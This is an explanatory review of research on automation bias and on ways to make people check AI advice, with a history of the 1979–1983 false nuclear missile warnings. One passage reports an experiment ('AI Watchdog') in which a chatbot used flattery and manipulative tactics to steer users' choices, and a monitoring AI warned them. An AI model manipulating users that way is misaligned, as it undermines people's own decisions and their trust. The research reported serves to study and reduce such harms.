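Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered the most influential explanation of automation bias in a 2010 review. Researchers had treated automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually while busy with something else. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. When an aid is usually right, people move their attention to other tasks. This usually causes no harm, so they check even less. When the aid fails, they are no longer looking at the evidence that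 would reveal the failure. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that researchers still disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are separate phenomena.

Later laboratory work found three ways people end up following a wrong instruction. Some skip part of the checking. Others see the contradictory evidence but discount it, and still others look straight at it without taking it in. In the warehouse example, requiring the analyst to open the photograph before asking for strike options would help only with skipped checks. The analyst could still open the photograph, see the bread vans and decide they must be carrying ammunition.

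In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the literature and found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically diagnosis, where the aid's output was complicated to check. Divided attention therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Comparing an instruction with a gauge takes a second, but establishing whether a building is still a military store may take several sources and an hour, so an analyst can be biased even with nothing else to do. Lyell and Coiera recommend reducing the mental effort that a decision demands. They also found that few studies had tested the size of the bias statistically against a control group, which makes its causes harder to establish.

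Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested some of these ideas with simulated prescriptions. Correct alerts reduced errors sharply, but neither task complexity nor interruptions changed the amount of automation bias, which is evidence against a simple explanation based on workload. But people with decision support spent less of their time looking at drug references, and those who looked less made more errors when the software was wrong. A quieter command post would therefore help only if officers used the time to consult the sources.

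### Experience, display and accountability

Goddard's review found that people with little experience of a task are more prone to automation bias but also gain most from an aid. Experience with the aid itself can increase the bias, since people in one study monitored a system less well as it became familiar. Officers who have used an AI-DSS for a year may therefore know more about targeting but check the software less. Confidence in one's own judgement tends to reduce reliance on an aid, while trust in the aid increases it. Heavy workloads usually increase reliance, but in one study harder cases made people look more closely.

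Kahn and colleagues compared Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. In the studies Goddard reviewed, people were more likely to follow wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently. They relied on an aid more appropriately when it updated its confidence with each piece of advice than when it gave one overall figure, though that benefit depends on the scores being well calibrated. Displays that described a problem also seemed to cause less harm than displays that gave commands, because a command lets the user skip a step in the reasoning. An AI-DSS could display "vehicle with a long tube, parked beside a clinic" and leave the analyst to work out whether it was a target.

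Experiments on accountability gave mixed results. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who were told they would have to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. But Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers made that comparison after the fact, so feeling accountable may not have caused the checking. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Requiring an officer to sign for each strike therefore does not guarantee that the officer will review it more carefully.

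### Training and a second crew member

The experiment in Skitka's report tested training, a second person and an on-screen warning together. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and another that they must. They told a third group to verify and also taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with each instruction.

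Only explaining the errors to students reduced commission errors, and no form of training reduced omission errors. Students who received the explanation still followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.31 for those taught that they must verify and 3.84 for those taught only that they could. The flights came straight after the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last for months. Goddard also mentions a later study in which training appeared to have no effect.

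Neither the on-screen reminder nor the second person made a difference. Overall, students followed 54% of the wrong instructions. If two people checked independently and each followed 54%, both would follow the same wrong instruction only 29% of the time. Pairs did no better than individuals, so their checks can't have been independent. The co-pilots were also working through multiplication problems, and they watched the same display as the pilots. Having a second person approve decisions from the same display is therefore weak protection, though a reviewer with no other duties and a separate source of information might do better.

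Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that training and new procedures, though popular remedies, don't address every cause of apparent over-reliance. Training would not help an alert analyst whose only source was the outdated entry that had caused the software's error.

### How a more accurate aid can let more errors through

Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Its reviewers see errors often, stay alert and catch 70 of them, so 30 get through. A new version makes only 50 errors. If the reviewers now catch only 30% of them, 35 get through, which is more than before even though the aid is more accurate. Halving the aid's errors reduces the number that get through only if the reviewers' miss rate less than doubles, and in this example it rises from 30% to 70%.

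Inattentive reviewers can let through only the mistakes the machine makes. Once it makes fewer than 30 per 1,000 recommendations, fewer errors must get through than with the old version, even if the reviewers approve everything. But a command that trusts the new version may also use it for more cases. With 2,000 recommendations at the same rates, 70 errors get through.

The numbers are invented, but several studies in Goddard's review support the assumption that people monitor less well when an aid is highly but not perfectly reliable. People were sometimes more vigilant when the aid was less reliable or when its reliability varied during the task. These results don't establish how often the fall in vigilance outweighs the gain in accuracy. To find out, an armed force would have to measure the errors left after human review with both the old and new versions. Testing the software alone would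 show only the fall from 100 mistakes to 50.

### Approving an action or vetoing it before a deadline

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies military interfaces, argued in 2004 that automation bias is a particular danger when people use intelligent aids under time pressure with many options to consider. She repeated the argument in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), giving emergency route planning and resource allocation as examples. In these tasks, a person may have no time to work out an alternative to the computer's answer.

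Engineers use "management by consent" for systems in which a person in the loop must approve each action, and "management by exception" for those in which a person on the loop can only veto. Cummings notes that during the Iraq war, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto a computer's solution.

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and the operator can examine only 60 before their deadlines, including 6 of the wrong ones. If the operator accepts wrong recommendations as often as the students in the 1999 experiment did, they will approve about 4 of the 6. Under management by consent, the 40 unexamined recommendations lapse, which leaves 4 wrongful actions but also prevents 36 sound ones. Under management by exception, all 40 go ahead, and the number of wrongful actions rises to 8. Management by consent has the same result if the operator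 approves the unread recommendations to keep up. A consent rule therefore protects people only if the operator can let a deadline pass without penalty.

Cummings also fears that an interface can become a "moral buffer", which lets users distance themselves from the harm they cause and feel that the computer is responsible. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes partly from experiments on physical distance. In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, 70% of participants refused to shock a person they could see, but only 35% refused when the person was out of sight. To keep responsibility clear, Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, which conflicts with the common proposal to add reviewers. The experiment with 144 students supports neither side, because adding a second person had no effect on the number of errors.

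### Experiments with current AI systems

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades with a right suggestion | Correct grades with a wrong suggestion |
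|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The results support the older finding that experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. They don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the study compared readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with correct ones, not to unaided readings. Some of the gap may exist because the correct suggestions helped the radiologists. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would probably accept.

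Language models may add to the problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. A plausible reason is that fluent, confident text seems more reliable than it is. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

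A study by Ong and colleagues, described in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, complicates the older finding that confident people rely less on an aid. Clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With it, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even in cases where they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. An officer's confidence may protect against automation bias if it comes before the machine's advice, but confidence that comes from talking to the machine doesn't show that the officer checked the advice independently. If a commander asks "are you sure?" after the consultation, the officer could be more confident in a worse answer.

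Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies of AI aids from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. They confirm that professional experience and the difficulty of checking affect automation bias. Their findings weaken the hope that explanations can solve the problem. Goddard had cited an earlier study in which people relied on an aid more appropriately once they understood its reasoning. In the newer studies, explanations often made a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Putting more effort into checking made people less complacent about wrong recommendations, so Romeo and Conti want explanations that prompt users to verify the answer themselves.

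## Experiments that make people slow down before accepting advice

Designers can make users do some of the thinking before they can accept a recommendation. A step that interrupts quick, habitual judgment at the moment of decision is called a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives two examples, which are checklists and requiring a doctor to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. The early medical results were mixed. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a checklist improved medical students' decisions in written cases, but training students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors in computer-based cases.

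A pause can give a person more time to think, allow new information to arrive, or let the person form a judgment before seeing the machine's answer. Each purpose needs a different procedure. A timer is enough to provide more time, but getting new information might require another drone pass, and an independent judgment requires a screen that hides the recommendation at first.

### Deciding before the advice appears

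In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and pick a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave a suggestion with an explanation, but it identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the scored questions. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds while the screen said that the AI was processing the image, or click a button to see the suggestion.

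When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once repeated the mistake 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the three forcing designs. The first group found the right ingredient 8% of the time and the forcing group 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another. People could form their own answer during the 30-second wait, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of forming an independent judgment.

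Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. People did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, so they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply that, per 100 questions, forcing gained about 5 right answers where the advice was bad and lost about 4 where it was good. If every recommendation were to attack, and errors had the losses used to illustrate Chow's rule (100 for a wrongful engagement, 20 for a missed threat), preventing 5 wrongful engagements while adding 4 missed threats would reduce the total loss by 420 per 100 cases. Forcing would then be worthwhile as long as the delay added a loss of less than about 4 per case.

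Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depended on "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the rate at which people found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among those who scored high and from 9% to 26% among those who scored low. But only the high scorers got significantly better at giving the complete answer, which also required choosing the best replacement. On hard tasks, forcing may therefore be least useful to people who dislike mental effort.

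### More time with the advice on the screen

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested the effect of time alone. They trained 47 people to predict whether a student would pass a course, then gave them 36 cases with the AI's prediction visible from the start. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on early. In eight cases that the AI had got right, the researchers reversed its prediction to see whether people would notice.

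Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second. In the other cases, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had. Extra time seems to help people use knowledge they already have, but an analyst who can't tell a fuel lorry from a rocket launcher under a tarpaulin will not learn to by looking at the same picture for longer.

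Another approach is to delay the advice. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, using an algorithm that helped people with simple visual judgments. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, reports that with the slower algorithm, people followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. That is better than a general loss of trust, which would have reduced both. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about their own estimate and compare it with the algorithm's, so having their own estimate may explain part of the benefit.

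However, people can also judge an answer's quality by how long it takes. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* found that people think prediction is easy for an algorithm, so a longer wait doesn't make them trust it more. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* warns of the opposite mistake, where people assume that a slower answer is better and trust it too much. A command that adds a delay should therefore tell its officers that the delay is not evidence about the target.

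### Giving more time to doubtful cases

When time is limited, it makes sense to spend it where the machine is most likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues worked out the best way to divide a reviewer's time, assuming that more time improves decisions when the machine's confidence is low but not when it is high. Under those assumptions, the best division gives each high-confidence case the minimum time and shares the rest among the low-confidence cases. Suppose an officer has 200 minutes for 100 recommendations, of which 20 have low confidence. If the minimum is one minute each, the 80 high-confidence cases take 80 minutes, which leaves six minutes for each low-confidence case.

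They tested the rule on 479 people, again with predictions about students. This time participants had three facts about each student that the AI lacked. People under the rule had 25 seconds for low-confidence cases and 10 for the rest. Comparison groups had the same average time, spread evenly or at random. Another group had the rule's time limits and also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high".

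When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the group that saw the confidence label was right 43.8% of the time. The group with the same timing but no label was right 37.5% of the time, hardly better than the comparison groups at 36%. The label may have helped because it explained the extra time or because it warned people about the advice, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group.

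Without the label, the rule may even have reduced trust in the AI. People agreed with its high-confidence predictions 84% of the time, against 88% in the comparison groups. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long pauses made the AI seem worse than it was, because they came only with doubtful predictions. The rule also depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated. If an AI-DSS assigned high confidence to a wrong target and low confidence to a correct one, the officer would get one minute for the wrong target and six for the correct one. Rastogi and colleagues therefore recommend some human review even of high-confidence cases.

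### Accuracy and speed under time pressure

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens using a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, and half of them saw timers that pressed them to finish each case within a minute.

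| Under time pressure | Time per case | Poor advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | 41 seconds | 59% | 74% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 55 seconds | 44% | 76% |

The difference in accuracy was too small to be reliable, but the other two differences were significant. At these speeds, a person who sees the advice at once gets through about 29 cases in 20 minutes and follows 7 poor recommendations, while a person who answers first gets through 22 and follows 4. Whether the seven extra cases justify three more mistakes depends on what happens to a case that nobody reaches. Answering first is clearly better if an unreviewed strike lapses and the target will still be there tomorrow, but it may not be if the cases are incoming missiles.

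People who relied on the AI more than others in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis, answering first raised the accuracy of these heavy users on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. It did little for the others except slow them down. A command could therefore save time by applying the strictest procedure only to officers who often accept bad advice in exercises, and only in difficult cases.

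But using friction selectively has a risk. Without time pressure, people relied more on immediate advice when they received it for only some of their cases than when they received it for all of them. An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found that participants who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after the timers were removed. Officers coming off a busy shift may therefore need more than a longer deadline to make use of the extra time.

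### Warnings, written replies and withheld advice

Recent studies give less reason to think that more effort always leads to better checking. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other manipulative tactics to steer their choices. For some of them, a second AI monitored the conversation and warned them when it detected manipulation. The warning reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 72% to 54%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the share was 63%, which was not reliably different from either figure. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the written reply, but its results don't support requiring one.

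The warning gave people new information, while the written reply only gave them more work. But a warning from software is also machine advice. The monitor's labels matched the script about 80% of the time during the experiment, so users who trusted every warning would still have shown automation bias, this time by relying too much on the monitor.

Other results conflict. *AI Watchdog* cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of biased AI advice on decisions about mental health emergencies. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. For writing, *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which people who developed ideas before getting help from a language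 model had more original ideas than people who had the model from the start. This result concerns originality rather than accuracy, but it supports the idea that whether people think before getting help matters with language models too.

A system can also withhold its advice when it is unsure. In the clinical study *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025), this approach made automation bias less harmful overall but led to more missed cases. In a command post, a missed case would be a real threat that an officer dismisses or overlooks. When a system refers a case to an officer without showing its answer, it should therefore still indicate that there is something to examine.

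People also have to be willing to stay undecided. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less likely to withhold judgment, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them override the advice more often, but they still said "I don't know" less often than people without AI. After a pause, an unsure officer may therefore approve or reject a strike when it would be better to ask for another drone pass.

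### Whether time, information or an independent judgment helps most

In the experiment with 479 people, one group had 25 seconds per case and no AI advice, while another had the same time and saw the advice. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, the group without advice was right 61.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the group that saw it. Seeing the wrong answer therefore lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points, and adding the confidence label recovered only 6 of them. The group without advice did no better overall, because it also missed out on the AI's correct predictions. Having people answer first and see the advice afterwards is an attempt to protect them from the AI's errors while still giving them its correct predictions.

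The benefit of making an independent first judgment is therefore the best supported of the three effects, although the evidence is mixed. Swaroop and colleagues found no significant benefit from answering first when people had no time pressure. They suggest that their unfamiliar puzzles may have made everyone think carefully anyway. Routine target review, in which one vehicle looks much like the next, is more likely to produce the habit of accepting advice without careful thought, which forcing is meant to break.

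The evidence for time alone is weaker. Extra time helped in the experiment with 47 people, who knew enough to spot the errors, but in the larger experiment, more time without an explanation made almost no difference. The warnings in *AI Watchdog* are an encouraging sign that new information helps, but none of these experiments let participants collect new evidence about the case. Gathering such evidence may be the most useful thing an officer could do in a twenty-minute pause, but it remains largely untested.

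### Reflection machines and defeaters

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at the evidence against a recommendation, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence but follow the recommendation anyway. They argue that strong bias defeats the purpose of having a person in the loop, because the person no longer decides on the merits of the particular case.

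Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two remedies for automation bias. A reflection machine is software that asks the user questions about a recommendation without giving an answer of its own. It might ask an analyst what else could explain the traffic at a warehouse, or which fact would change their mind. A defeater is a built-in message that gives the user a reason to doubt the recommendation. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the data, for example by pointing out that an entry is three years old. A rebutting defeater supports a different conclusion, for example by showing that vans at the warehouse are being loaded with bread. The researchers prefer rebutting defeaters because these put the contrary evidence in front of the user.

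The paper is a philosophical argument and tests neither tool. Li's experiment with guided reflection comes closest to testing a reflection machine, and its result was positive. The warnings in *AI Watchdog* resemble undercutting defeaters, and they worked. Requiring a reply, which is closer to a reflection machine, added no detectable benefit. Neither experiment involved trained officers or decisions about force.

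Users might also defer to the reflection machine. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that it only asks questions and doesn't present facts for the user to accept. This is only partly convincing, because a question such as "Could the vans be carrying ammunition?" can suggest its own answer to an analyst. Too many defeaters could overload the user or become a formality. The paper leaves the right number to future research and limits both tools to tasks without severe time pressure.

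### Resentment, habit and lost good advice

Users may resent being slowed down. In the meal experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted those designs slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. But people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a command that chose its software by user survey could end up with the version that lets through the most errors.

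Making friction optional may not work, because the people who most need to slow down may be the least willing to do so. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers using AI to generate ideas, describes a participant who copied the AI's output word for word and rejected any friction. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 24 people tried six kinds of friction in a writing task. All six increased the workload and the time taken, and participants changed how they worked in response. Armed forces can order officers to follow a procedure, but officers can still look for ways around it. For example, an officer who must enter a judgment before seeing the machine's could type "valid target" every time.

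A serious objection is that people may come to answer a forcing step out of habit. The main experiments lasted less than an hour, so they can't show whether such a step still works after six months of daily use. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a reflection machine can vary its questions and respond to what the user writes, which makes stock answers harder to give. They also point out that if officers must write a long justification only when they reject a recommendation, accepting it becomes the easy option. Requiring a reason for either decision would at least remove that advantage. A command could test for habit by adding known errors to the queue during exercises and checking whether officers catch as many in the sixth month as in the first.

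Slowing people down may also lead them to reject good advice, as the losses in the meal experiment suggest. Telling them why they are waiting may help, since the drop in agreement with high-confidence predictions was smaller when participants could see the AI's confidence. Staff can also sometimes reconsider a recommendation that was wrongly rejected. If the analyst rejects a genuine arms store, staff can nominate it again the next day, unless someone has moved the weapons overnight.

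## False missile warnings, 1979 to 1983

During the Cold War, officers who watched for missile attacks had only minutes to decide whether a warning was real, and unlike in the experiments, people could die if they took too long. In the United States, they followed a fixed series of conference calls, each bringing in more senior people who could order a larger response. The officers quickly recognised that the warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false, but forces sometimes kept responding afterwards.

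### The three conferences

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the system worked. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars tracked the missiles. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. All four also received data directly from the satellites and the newest radars, so their officers could compare NORAD's results with the sensor data.

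| Conference | What called it | Who joined | What could follow | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Ambiguous or threatening data, or a change to a sensor | Duty officers at the command posts | NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat | 3,703 routine, 147 on possible threats |
| Threat assessment | A possible threat to North America | Senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Steps to help forces survive, such as sending up airborne command posts | 4 |
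| Missile attack | A threat that persisted | All senior personnel, including the president | A decision on retaliation | 0 |

There were about seven missile display conferences a day. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counts five threat assessment conferences, including one on 6 June 1980. The 6 June entry is probably a mistake, since the military's own accounts of that day mention only a missile display conference.

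Real objects triggered two of the four threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four training missiles from the Kuril Islands, and one missile's possible paths crossed Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the conference ended after five minutes, when trackers placed the impacts in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

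### The test attack of 9 November 1979

The other two conferences dealt with attacks that existed only in NORAD's computers. Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, a simulated attack entered the live warning system and appeared on screens at NORAD and the Pentagon. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes Defence Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and its staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false. An officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

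Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally but showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no missiles. According to Brown, the conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time from the first test data to NORAD's assessment at eight minutes.

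Sources also differ on how far the alert spread. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the underground crews of Minuteman nuclear missiles received a preliminary warning, but Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Both could be right if the crews received a message but no order to prepare.

The investigation did not establish that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, although Forden and many others say so. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. NORAD began building a separate site for tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records that, before the site opened, a simulated target in a radar test was mistaken for a real one and led to another missile display conference.

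### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Even so, within two minutes of the first warning, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown explained to Carter that SAC took this precaution even when it knew that the data were ambiguous. When the screen cleared, the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board.

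SAC's screen then showed 2,020 missiles, and the Pentagon's showed 200 and later another 220 that had supposedly already landed. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

Yet the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say he did this "as a way of terminating the incident" and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and it left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false figure. Escalation was therefore a poor way to close a false alarm, and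 a rule letting duty officers dismiss a faulty display themselves would have served them better.

The cause was a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent out NORAD's messages. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed correct, so its staff could not see what the other posts saw.

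On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was running the same equipment to find it. Engineers had installed software to catch the error, but it failed. SAC started its aircraft engines again, although everyone now knew the system could show false attacks. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and the missile display conference lasted about two minutes. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false figure.

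NORAD then removed missile counts from its test messages and installed a screen that showed what it was sending. The command posts also kept a telephone line open so that people could override false computer data, according to a White House fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser. The most important change was to SAC's rule for sending crews to their aircraft. Any indication of an attack had been enough, but under the new rule, set out in *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), SAC would first wait for NORAD to report sufficient confidence in its system or for direct data from the sensors.

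### Stanislav Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile and then four more, and rated the reliability of the alert "highest". Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alert in a satellite system that was about a year old.

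He later gave several reasons. He told Forden's sources that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said that radar operators had seen nothing, and that he doubted whether a real target could have passed all 28 or 29 of the system's checks so clearly. He also cited a gut feeling. He put the odds at 50-50, and knew he had been right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

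These reasons were weaker than the evidence the American officers had. Ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection in the first minutes proved little. The argument from five missiles assumed that the United States would attack with everything at once. Forden points out that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false launches, Soviet leaders might have believed they were real. Petrov's reasoning would then have supported the alarm.

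Sources disagree about how much depended on Petrov. The BBC says that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if he had. But Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) says that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. If so, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors, but he gave them a reason to disbelieve it.

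It is doubtful that Soviet leaders would have launched missiles in response to Petrov's alarm. At least three levels of command above him would have assessed it. The Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so a satellite warning could at most have led to a preliminary command that readied those forces. The launch would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov's judgment still mattered, because nobody knows how his superiors would have reacted if he had confirmed an attack. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a time of high tension, with the United States preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe.

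### Why people caught the errors

The American officers did better than the students in the flight simulator, who followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. One likely reason is that checking was easy. Brown noted that the same boards displayed both the computer's output and the sensor readings, so the officers could see the conflict at a glance. The sensors were also independent of the part that had failed.

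An implausible pattern was a less dependable clue. It helped in June 1980, when the numbers changed erratically and differed between posts, but was little help in November 1979, because the test data simulated a realistic attack. An officer who rejects any pattern that looks wrong may also reject a real attack that does not follow the expected plan.

The officers also expected false alarms. They dealt with several ambiguous or routine detections a day, and none had ever been an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough in November 1979 to make staff sceptical from the start.

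A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an officer's initial estimate of the danger matters. Suppose that the sensors miss 1% of real attacks and correctly show nothing in 99% of false alarms. If the officer initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a warning is real, sensors that show nothing reduce it to about 1 in 100,000. In a crisis the officer might start at 1 in 10, and the same sensor reading would leave a chance of about 1 in 900. That may be too high to ignore when an attack could destroy a country's government and kill much of its population. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism appears in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), argued that the false alerts could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

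Expecting false alarms is also risky. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead officials to ignore a real one. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" in how officials handled the false alarms.

### Whether the same delay could be fatal

A missile from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to arrive, but one from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner and destroy command posts and radars. On 3 October 1979 Odom thought he had four or five minutes. The official assessment on 9 November took between six and eight minutes, which would have been too late for a missile that close. The 32 minutes on 3 June were longer than the flight time of a missile from the Soviet Union, although the officers had reached their conclusion much earlier.

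According to Robert Gates, later defence secretary, Brzezinski was woken at 3 a.m. with news of a Soviet attack. He knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He waited for confirmation, and a minute before he intended to call Carter, he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates's account is usually linked to the false alarm of 9 November 1979, but that alarm came at around 9 a.m., so the date or some of the details must be wrong.

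Planners had long wanted to launch before incoming missiles landed. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser quoted by the National Security Archive, hoped that early warning would let US missiles "be fired before they are destroyed". Hart and Goldwater also warned that an enemy might feed false data into the system before a real attack, and that staff busy looking for the fault could miss the attack itself.

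The best answer to this argument is to separate steps that commanders can reverse from those they cannot. Starting a bomber's engines gives it a better chance of escaping and commits nobody to an attack. Hart and Goldwater therefore defended SAC's response on 3 June as prudent. Forces that can survive a first strike make waiting less dangerous, so leaders need much less certainty to keep checking than to launch. This answer is weaker for land-based missiles, which stay in their silos until someone fires them. Bruce Blair, a critic of US launch plans, argued that the option to launch under attack had weakened the safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

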